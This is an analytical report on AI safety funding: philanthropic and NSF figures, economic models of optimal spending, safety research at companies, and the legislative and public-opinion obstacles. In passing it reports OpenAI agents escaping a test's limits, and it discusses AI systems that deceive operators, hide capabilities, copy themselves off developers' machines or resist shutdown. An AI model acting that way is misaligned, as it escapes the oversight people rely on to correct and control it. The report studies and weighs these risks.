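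Four purposes counted as trustworthy AI: interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. Together they received roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the directorate's AI money each year, with no clear trend. Including grants with one of these as a secondary aim raised the figure to about 18 per cent. Robustness got about 6 per cent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 per cent each. Privacy rose from under 1 per cent in 2018 to around 5 or 6 per cent in 2022.

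The small categories contain very few grants. Even if all 100 grants in a year's sample had concerned AI, a 2 per cent share would mean about two average-sized grants, and one large award could double that share. The totals are more reliable than the year-to-year changes, and FAS asks readers to treat all the figures with caution.

FAS also compared the roughly $20 million a year in NSF programmes devoted specifically to trustworthy AI with the nearly $800 million a year that NSF spent on AI research. The dedicated programmes' share was 2.5 per cent, far below the 10 to 15 per cent in the sample, because most grants for trustworthy AI came through general programmes. If the sampled percentages held for the whole $800 million, trustworthy AI would have received $80–120 million a year.

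Little of that was AI safety in the narrow sense. FAS's example of a robustness project helps an image-recognition model learn useful patterns instead of coincidences in its training data. The sample also ends in 2022, before most of the growth in safety papers.

### What donors give

Philanthropic money has grown quickly since then. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each of thirteen funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding public projects, is one of the thirteen.

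| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplying more than half in both years. Some money appears twice, since several of these organisations pass on what others on the list gave them. BlueDot, for instance, has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. Manifund thinks the double counting makes little difference overall. Removing Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund would cut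 the 2026 total by about $104 million, or 6 per cent. Longview mainly advises other donors, so its row could include more double counting.

The two largest figures for 2026 are even less reliable as measures of AI safety funding. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not AI alone. By November its public database listed about $287 million in grants for the year from the two relevant funds, and Coefficient had disclosed about $240 million more that was not yet in the database. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients.

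A stricter 2026 total, counting only the $527 million that Coefficient had disclosed and the $130 million that the foundation had described, and leaving the other rows unchanged, is about $1.26 billion. That is still more than double the 2025 total, so the growth does not depend on the generous estimates. A little of the growth comes from gaps in the 2025 column, because Astralis was already making grants by 2025.

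Some of this money pays for training courses, policy work, events and new organisations rather than research. But Manifund's total also omits several sources of funding. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million, over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Two US government bodies, NSF and the defence research agency DARPA, jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control and related subjects. The total also excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

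### A tiny share of what?

Campaigners often describe AI safety spending as a tiny share, and whether that is fair depends on what it is compared with. The table shows funding for NSF's dedicated programmes and the 2025 philanthropic total, each as a share of larger sums. The NSF amounts date from around 2022. Stanford HAI puts worldwide private investment in AI companies at $344.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure.

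| Divided by | NSF's dedicated programmes ($20M a year) | Philanthropic AI safety money ($566M) |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic AI safety money, 2025 ($566M) | 3.5% | – |
| NSF funding for AI research ($800M a year) | 2.5% | 71% |
| Private AI investment, 2025 ($344.7B) | 0.006% | 0.16% |

The $566 million is 71 per cent of one sum and 0.16 per cent of the other, but neither comparison is quite fair. The first compares donors from several countries, who pay for much besides research, with a single American agency. The second compares grants with money spent largely on chips, data centres and staff, and nobody would expect research on a product's dangers to cost as much as building it.

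Each comparison still suits a particular question. Comparing AI safety funding with other research budgets helps show whether science funders overlook the field, and donors' money is substantial by that standard. It is almost negligible next to what companies are investing, which is the better comparison for judging whether safety work can keep up with the technology.

The picture is much the same in 2026. AI companies took 82.7 per cent of the $515.8 billion in US venture deals in the first nine months (Dominguez 2026, *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3*), or about $427 billion. The expected $1.85 billion for safety is 0.43 per cent of that, and the percentage would be lower with a full year of deals and other countries included. Big technology companies are also spending heavily on data centres and other infrastructure. Based on their forecasts, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect total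 capital spending of $720–740 billion for the year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). With a fifth company, the total could reach $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*), and safety philanthropy would be 0.22 per cent of that. Adding the venture and capital spending totals together would count some money twice, because AI start-ups spend much of their investors' money renting the data centres.

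AI safety funding is growing faster in percentage terms than the four companies' capital spending. It will at least double in 2026, even on the stricter count, while the companies' capital spending in the third quarter was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier. But the gap in dollars is widening. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $96 billion more in that quarter than in the same quarter of 2025, roughly fifty times what donors expect to give to AI safety in the whole year.

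### Is AI safety research still neglected?

Hardly anyone worked on AI safety in 2019, when three leading conferences accepted nine papers on the subject between them. The field as a whole is no longer that small. One paper in twelve at those conferences is now about AI safety, which makes it an established specialism there, and researchers outside the field's own institutions write most of these papers.

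Safety is a small part of AI research. According to ETO, researchers published nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, about 10 per cent of all AI articles. That is more than three times the number on safety, even though ETO's safety count includes work on fairness and bias.

The claim of neglect is strongest for work aimed directly at systems that deceive or escape their operators. Such work is a small part of the published research, and some people who want to do it cannot get even modest sums. In a round that ended in July 2026, a new programme housed at Manifund received 581 applications for AI safety projects. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the programme had only $1 million and funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Another programme, for research on corrigibility, or how to build AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, drew more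 than 100 applicants to its first round and paid eight of them a total of $132,000. Some rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere, and some proposals were surely weak, but a shortage of willing people does not explain why this part of the field is so small.

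## How much spending the risk would justify, and why developers spend less

Whether AI safety gets too little money depends partly on what the money can achieve. It makes sense to pay for a cheap remedy to a modest danger, but not for research that could not reduce a grave one. The usual standard in economics is to keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar's worth of harm.

### The price of a 1 per cent risk

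US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this value to the danger that AI kills everyone. It implies that an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger arrives once in the next ten to twenty years, the payment spread over that period is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. This estimate counts only people alive today, and any concern for future generations would raise it.

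Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response, mostly by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 per cent to be the right amount. A more important difference here is that people who stayed at home could be fairly sure of lowering their risk of infection, while nobody can be that sure of what a billion dollars of AI safety research would do.

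Willingness to pay is therefore only half of the calculation. Jones's model also needs to know how much of the risk money could ever remove, and how fast spending would remove it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent over a decade, half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

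| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The spending it justified averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

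These percentages look too high compared with the sum that Jones began with. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the baseline case, it would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but only one year's lost consumption. If all ten years' lost consumption is included, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages have the same problem.

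A cruder test avoids it. There are about 340 million Americans, so at $10 million each their lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. An extra billion dollars is therefore worth spending if it lowers the chance of losing them all by at least one in 3.4 million. On Jones's baseline assumptions it would lower the chance by about one in 8.4 million, which is not enough. But those assumptions make the first billion almost exactly as useful as the three-hundredth, whereas funders try to pick the most promising projects first. Early spending would only have to be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes to be worthwhile. That seems likely enough to justify spending more than the roughly $1.85 billion that donors expect to give in 2026, but it is far from enough to show that a country should spend a tenth of its income.

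Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a similarly large figure by another method. They calculated how much consumption a planner acting for everyone would give up every year, for ever, to swap a future with risky AI for an equally rich one that is certainly safe. Even at a 1 per cent risk, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent. They concluded that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, their figure is the most that people should pay for complete safety, which no research programme can offer.

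### What a company counts

Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people other than the company that caused it. Economists call this an externality, and a simple model shows how it reduces the company's spending on safety.

Suppose that a disaster would cost D and that its probability is p0 if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending s lowers the probability to p0·exp(−ks), where k measures how well the money works. Society wants the lowest total of spending and expected damage, so it minimises

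s + p0·exp(−ks)·D.

A company that bears only a share φ of the damage minimises

s + φ·p0·exp(−ks)·D.

Society should stop spending when another dollar prevents exactly a dollar of expected damage, which happens at s = ln(k·p0·D)/k. The company stops at s = ln(φ·k·p0·D)/k. When both amounts are positive, the company spends ln(1/φ)/k less than society should.

If the company bears 1 per cent of the harm and k is 1 per billion dollars, the gap is ln(100) billion dollars, or about $4.6 billion. The table is also based on a disaster that would cost $100 trillion and would have a 1 per cent chance of happening without any safety spending. All these numbers are illustrative.

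| Share of the harm the company bears | Company spends | Gap from society's choice | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.9bn | $0 | 0.001% |
| 10% | $4.6bn | $2.3bn | 0.01% |
| 1% | $2.3bn | $4.6bn | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | $0 | $6.9bn | 1% |

The size of the disaster does not appear in the formula for the gap, because a worse disaster raises the company's spending and society's best amount equally. The effectiveness of the money, k, matters a great deal. Setting k at 1 is very optimistic, since each billion dollars then removes 63 per cent of the remaining risk. With k at 0.1, society should spend $46 billion and the company would spend nothing.

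A developer could plausibly bear only 1 per cent of the cost of a very large disaster, because a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than $1 trillion, even if it does $100 trillion of damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance business, lists this among the reasons why AI developers take too little care, and proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes. When harms are smaller, developers more often avoid paying because victims cannot trace the damage to its source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse or delayed.

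### Rivals, delay and sales

The model includes only one company, but competitors can use a published safety method for free, while the company that developed it has paid the whole cost. Trout points out that much of this cost comes upfront, which makes the problem worse. Spending would still be inadequate if several companies faced the same danger. If each company's research protected all of them equally, each would have less reason to spend when a rival was already spending, and total spending would be no higher than the company with the most at stake would have chosen alone.

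Safety work can also take time, and a developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing through what forecasters call the takeoff period, from AI that can do a programmer's job to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Each developer gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model, the period lasts 18 months if the developers race without limits. Limiting the share of computing power that all three put into research would extend it to 69 months, while one developer slowing down alone would extend it much less.

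Profit-seeking companies might still slow down without being told to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a game between two equally advanced companies. In one outcome, both pause when their models are only a little beyond what safety research can handle, but race if the models are too far ahead. Racing at full speed throughout is also a stable outcome, even when safety research can advance almost as fast as the technology.

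People behave somewhat similarly in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. A company's board has more time to think and much more to lose than someone playing a game, so the experiment is only suggestive. But players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices, which makes it harder to blame unsafe development entirely on reckless individuals.

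Business customers, however, give developers a reason to spend more on safety. A bank that builds a service on someone else's AI model pays when the model misbehaves, so it should be willing to pay more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which the developer recovers some of its safety spending through higher fees, and competition among business customers generally leads to more safety. This incentive covers only harms that customers have to pay for, so a bank has much less reason to pay for a chatbot that cannot help a stranger make a pathogen than for one that does not insult its clients.

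### Where the computing power would come from

Safety research takes chips as well as money and staff, and developers use the same chips to build better models and serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks which of those two uses developers should cut to free chips for safety. Gan models a developer that initially puts 50 per cent of its computing power into making models more capable, 5 per cent into safety and 45 per cent into serving customers. The 18-month takeoff period and 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

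A regulator then makes customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive in that period. This raises safety's share of computing power to 14.8 per cent throughout and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. If the developer does more of the safety work early, with the same total loss to customers, the chance falls to 51 per cent. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less at that stage because the models are not yet so useful. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of computing power devoted to safety.

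Taking the chips from capability research instead would give safety researchers more time, but everyone would wait longer for the finished model. Halving capability research would delay it by about four months. The better source depends largely on how soon the research chips could serve customers once the takeoff period ended. If they could do so at once, the chips for extra safety work should come from those serving customers at the outset, because customers would lose a great deal later from a delay. If they could not, some chips should come from capability research too.

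The answer also changes when research takes up more than about 64 per cent of computing power, because each cut then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. Gan concludes from that figure that extra safety work should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's own use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

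Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. This assumption guarantees that safety work is worth a good deal, so none of this is a forecast. The more useful result is that the sacrifice, two months' worth of services, is not ruinous. But a company that made this sacrifice alone would lose customers and share the benefit with everybody else.

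### What the companies publish

If these models are roughly right, companies should favour safety research that also improves their products. Their publications offer a partial test.

The oldest of three counts is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback. That method began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and is a large part of why people want to use them. Another 19 papers were on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on testing for dangerous capabilities. Only one studied models deliberately built to misbehave. None studied the dangers of AI systems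 interacting with each other, or how to control a model that may be working against its developer.

The large share for human feedback fits the models. Interpretability fits less well, since few customers choose a chatbot because researchers can read its internal activity. Delaney and colleagues note that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and their staff may simply care about the subject. Delaney and colleagues also expected three kinds of work to stay short of company money: deliberately built examples of misbehaviour, interacting AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. The mapping is now more than two years old, so it shows what companies did early on but is a poor guide to what they do now.

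Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted AI safety in the wide sense. They examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. With credit for joint papers divided, safety made up a larger share of the companies' output (16 per cent) than of the universities' (12 per cent).

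Strauss and colleagues found gaps in research on what happens after a product goes on sale. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers covered subjects such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, but a paper showing that a chatbot misleads patients could end up as evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues also argue that interest in existential risk has drawn researchers towards the model itself and away from its everyday use. That explanation is in tension with the claim that companies neglect catastrophic risk, although companies could easily be doing too little about both catastrophic risk and everyday use.

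*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, is the most recent count. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and a language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. Safety's share had risen at OpenAI, edged up at Google DeepMind and fallen clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. The author warns that Anthropic may just be writing more about its products. A blog post on a company's front page is also very different from an entry in a list of papers.

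All three counts measure what companies choose to show. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself: publishing could help competitors or reveal to attackers which defences they have to beat, or nobody may want to spend weeks writing the research up. Secrecy about other research can be even more misleading. If a company published 10 safety papers and 90 others one year, then decided that most of the others were too valuable to share and published 10 and 30 the next, safety's share of its papers would rise from 10 to 25 per cent with no increase in safety spending. This may already have happened, as Strauss and colleagues saw signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

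Papers also differ enormously in cost. One may need a laptop and a month of somebody's time, while another may need thousands of chips. According to a figure Gan takes from Anthropic, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. Such direct figures are rare, and this one could understate the effort, because some safety work, including much of interpretability, depends more on thought than on computing power. Nobody outside the companies can say what they spend on AI safety, and the publication counts do not show whether it is too little.

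### Whether the danger justifies the attention

Some critics think AI safety already gets more attention than the arguments for it deserve. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful version of this case in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He criticizes the argument that advanced AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and that they will end up disempowering humanity.

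Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but so is money, and most people who want money do not rob banks, because they care about other things as well. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Developers will surely make mistakes in the goals they give their systems, but some mistakes, such as overvaluing green tea, would be harmless. Many of the known examples of seriously mistaken goals come from very simple programs, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys when it should have been opening chests. Language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

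Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which campaigners sometimes take as proof that AI systems will resist being switched off. Roughly, the theorem shows that for most possible goals it is better to keep more options open, and a system that has been switched off has none. Thorstad responds by imagining Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can move between but never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, Dreamland offers more options than the real world, so most systems should go there. If that seems absurd, then counting possible goals is little evidence of which goals a trained system will have.

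Thorstad concludes from this that the "unprecedented level of international concern" about existential risk needs an equally strong argument and does not yet have one. The criticism of the theorem is persuasive, but the exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still behave differently when working on a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reportedly escaped the limits of a test, and a House of Commons committee raised the reports with the minister. These reports concern what systems did rather than what they said in conversation, although escaping a test is far less serious than seizing power over humanity.

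Even if Thorstad is right, there is still a case for spending. Deliberate misuse, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, does not depend on AI systems having goals of their own. Nor does disaster have to be likely. If the chance were one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, an extra billion dollars would still be worth spending, by the crude test above, if it removed about 0.3 per cent of the danger. But the same argument works for almost any frightening idea to which someone attaches a small probability. Legislators cannot take up all of them, and Thorstad is right that poverty, global health and climate change compete for the same attention.

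Another objection is that the danger is real but does not need its own budget. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument: AI threatens human existence only through human frailty, there are already good reasons to reduce that frailty, and so AI takeover scenarios need few dedicated resources. The last step is the doubtful one, as the paper acknowledges. Better ethics training for engineers might well prevent some disasters, but it would not teach them how to detect a model that is hiding what it can do.

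### Whether good projects exist

Money may also achieve little if there are few good projects to fund. Doubling the budget of a small field could just bid up salaries or pay for weaker work.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 specialists to rate the ones they knew. The 53 who took part rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each of those areas. One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. All but one gave at least one area 4 or more on both statements.

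That test is easier to pass than it sounds. People rated about five areas each, generally in their own specialities, and few researchers think their own field is both unimportant and unlikely to make progress. Many of the averages also come from only three or four people. The top-ranked area, forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow, got a perfect score for importance from three raters. Monitoring AI agents scored nearly as well with nine raters, and work on uncovering hidden abilities did well with sixteen, so those results are somewhat more reliable.

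The survey is good evidence that there was useful work to fund in early 2025, but weaker evidence that the field can absorb billions. Thirteen of the fifteen areas that O'Brien and colleagues list as most promising averaged at least 4 on both scales. Giving each of those thirteen $10 million would cost $130 million, about 7 per cent of what donors expect to give in 2026. Yet larger totals do not mean that every good project finds a funder. In the summer of 2025, Manifund's programme did not fund dozens of projects that reviewers had endorsed.

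Bigger sums might make more difference in the areas that the experts rated as important but hard. Most of these concern computer security, such as protecting the files that contain a model or stopping a model from copying itself off its developer's machines. Stopping self-copying scored 4 for importance but only 2.75 for what $10 million could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues think such problems probably need larger programmes that run for several years, which are harder to ask a funder for than another small grant.

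## Limited time, staff and votes in legislatures

Legislators who agree that AI safety deserves more money or stricter rules still have to find time for it. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill with little effort, but passing it takes staff work, committee time, floor time and a majority in both chambers, all of which are scarce.

### The route from a bill to a law

Suppose a member of the House of Representatives wants AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the government. An aide has to work out what counts as an incident, lawyers have to draft the text, and the member has to persuade colleagues to cosponsor it. The office can easily drop the idea at this stage, because the same aide may be dealing with a hospital closure and a dispute over water rights.

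The House then sends the bill to the committees with authority over its subject. A reporting rule for AI could go to the commerce committee, the science committee or, if it covers military systems, the armed services committee, and sometimes to several at once. Each chair can choose not to act on it. The Workforce Transparency Act of 2026, which Mark Warner introduced in the Senate, is an example of a bill at this stage. According to the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, a list of federal bills kept by the think tank American Action Forum, it has one cosponsor and no companion bill in the House, and it is before a committee that also handles health, education and pensions.

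If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing and later meet to amend the bill and vote on it. A bill the committee approves still needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders control. The Senate can pass a bill in moments if no senator objects, but one objection can lead to days of procedure, and ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. The other chamber then has to pass the same text. Any bill unfinished when the two-year Congress ends expires, and its supporters have to start again.

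A bill that is likely to pass each stage can still be unlikely to pass them all. With an 80 per cent chance at each of seven independent stages, its overall chance would be 21 per cent. At 50 per cent a stage, it would be under 1 per cent. The real odds differ widely between stages, and most bills stop in committee. Only about 2 per cent of the bills introduced in a recent Congress became law as standalone bills.

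### Bills that cannot wait

Some bills have a deadline. The federal financial year starts on 1 October, and agencies without a spending bill by then must close many of their operations unless Congress agrees on a stopgap. Other laws, such as those behind flood insurance and some surveillance powers, expire on a fixed date. People affected by a missed deadline complain to leaders within days, whereas ignoring a bill on AI safety leaves the law as it was and causes no visible disruption.

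Leaders could all believe that AI is the bigger problem and still take up the spending bills first. Putting off an optional bill for one more week is nearly always reasonable, but a Congress lasts only about a hundred weeks, so repeated delays can leave no time to pass it.

Members can bypass the queue by attaching a proposal to a bill that has to pass. In January 2026, a package of spending bills included up to $10 million for the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The package also set aside at least $55 million for the government's existing programmes on measuring AI. This approach works well for funding and for instructions to agencies, but less well for new duties on private companies, because the rules of both chambers of Congress discourage new regulation in spending bills, although members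 often waive them.

### Bills introduced and laws passed

In Stanford HAI's figures for Congress in 2024, shown in the table below, AI bills succeeded at about the same rate as bills in general, so they don't seem to face special resistance. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one law enacted in the current Congress as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual images published without consent. The true number may be higher, because the tracker covers only selected topics and a paragraph on AI in a long spending or defence bill is easy to miss.

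State legislatures pass a much larger share of their AI bills. The state figures below come from *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation.

| | AI bills introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2024 | 221 | 4 | 1.8% |
| All states, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| All states, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |

The states' total is large mainly because there are fifty of them. In 2025 they passed about three AI laws each, no more than Congress passed in 2024. But the difference in success rates is too large to be explained by different ways of counting. In most states one party controls both chambers and the governor's office, and few state senates require close to 60 per cent of the votes to end a debate.

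State legislators' interest also grew faster than their output. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of bills rose by 91 per cent and the number of laws by 45 per cent. Supporters and opponents of federal preemption, which would override state AI laws, can each cite the figure that helps their case. Before a House hearing, the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America (2025) responded to the complaint that companies face a patchwork of state rules by stressing that very few of 1,065 state bills had become law.

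More sitting days do not necessarily produce more laws. According to *More than 1000 AI Bills Later*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, New York's legislature considered 76 bills across the five most common AI topics in 2025 and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. New York's legislature meets every year, while the regular session in Texas lasts 140 days every other year. Each state had one party in full control, so divided government does not explain the difference. Perhaps Texas legislators have to be more selective about which bills they file.

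A count of laws gives a staff training requirement the same weight as safety duties for AI developers. Some of the Texas laws were fairly easy to pass. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) describes laws that created a division to help state agencies use AI, required AI training for some employees, and ordered an inventory of the state's AI systems. Laws like these have few outside opponents because they direct the state's own agencies. Across the country, 13 of 64 bills on governments' own use of AI passed, or 20 per cent. New York's short list included the RAISE Act, one of the first American laws to put safety duties on developers of the most capable models. California passed a similar law the same year.

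### Who advises the members

A member of the House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, and many of them work in the district or answer constituents. Aides who cover technology usually cover several other subjects too, and few have a technical background. Congress used to get more help from the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office's staff of about 140 wrote detailed studies for committees on subjects such as nuclear war and genetic engineering. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own costs stopped funding the office, saving roughly $20 million a year.

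Congress has rebuilt some of the capacity it lost in that closure, which campaigners for better technical advice often cite. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has run a science and technology team since 2019 and publishes broadly similar assessments. Members can also ask the Congressional Research Service for briefings.

More expertise would probably improve bills more than it would increase the number of laws passed. An adviser who understands how developers test models can stop a member from proposing a test that does not exist, but cannot make a committee chair schedule a vote. Britain's Parliament has had its own science office since 1989, yet most of its December 2025 debate on AI safety was about other subjects, and the debate led to no bill.

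### What state AI committees study

States with little technical staff often ask a temporary committee or task force to study AI first. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked at which benefits and risks these bodies consider. They ran up to 64 web searches per state and found that 31 states had set up an AI committee and 18 of these had published a report. The reports date from 2020 to 2025 and are 5 to 100 pages long.

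The researchers scored how each report covered AI's benefits in nine areas, such as health and education. A report got 0 points for an area if it did not mention benefits, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them properly. The researchers scored risks the same way, so across all 18 reports an area could get at most 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. In agriculture, the committees described benefits such as better crop yields but no risks.

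Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the risks in the reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a database built from 65 documents that classify the dangers of AI.

| Risk | Share of the literature | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI works less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
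| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, as the researchers admit, because the documents in the database were written to list risks and the state reports were not. This difference in purpose cannot fully explain which risks the reports left out, since half of them discussed unequal performance and none discussed AI systems pursuing their own goals. About three of the 18 reports discussed mass harm. The paper's text gives 13 per cent, which does not correspond to a whole number of reports.

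The committees' instructions probably determined much of this before the first meeting. Ten of the reports gave better government operations as a reason for the committee's work, and eleven gave economic growth. Georgia's committee had to examine current and future uses of AI in the state, and Indiana's had to study its use by state agencies. A committee that asks how a benefits office could use a chatbot will come across leaked data, biased decisions and staff who trust the chatbot too much. It has no particular reason to ask whether a much more capable system could escape its developer's control. Many state legislators would also see that question as a federal responsibility. The choice of outside participants matters too. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 came from industry.

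Several committees recommended more study. Vermont's advised against new state regulation of AI for now, Connecticut's wanted a permanent advisory committee, and Georgia's urged the legislature to keep monitoring the law. A study can therefore keep a subject on Kingdon's governmental agenda for years without moving it to the decision agenda. But Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped, or the same interested legislators may have pushed for both the committees and the laws. The committees' reports predate the OpenAI incident of July 2026, so later reports may differ.

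### Many people worry, few put AI first

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, polled American adults in late September 2026. It found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

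Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Slightly more than half of these were "very" concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

Poll questions about concern let people say they are very concerned about AI, rents, crime and the climate all at once. Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote or set priorities. Pollsters get closer to measuring it by making people choose between issues.

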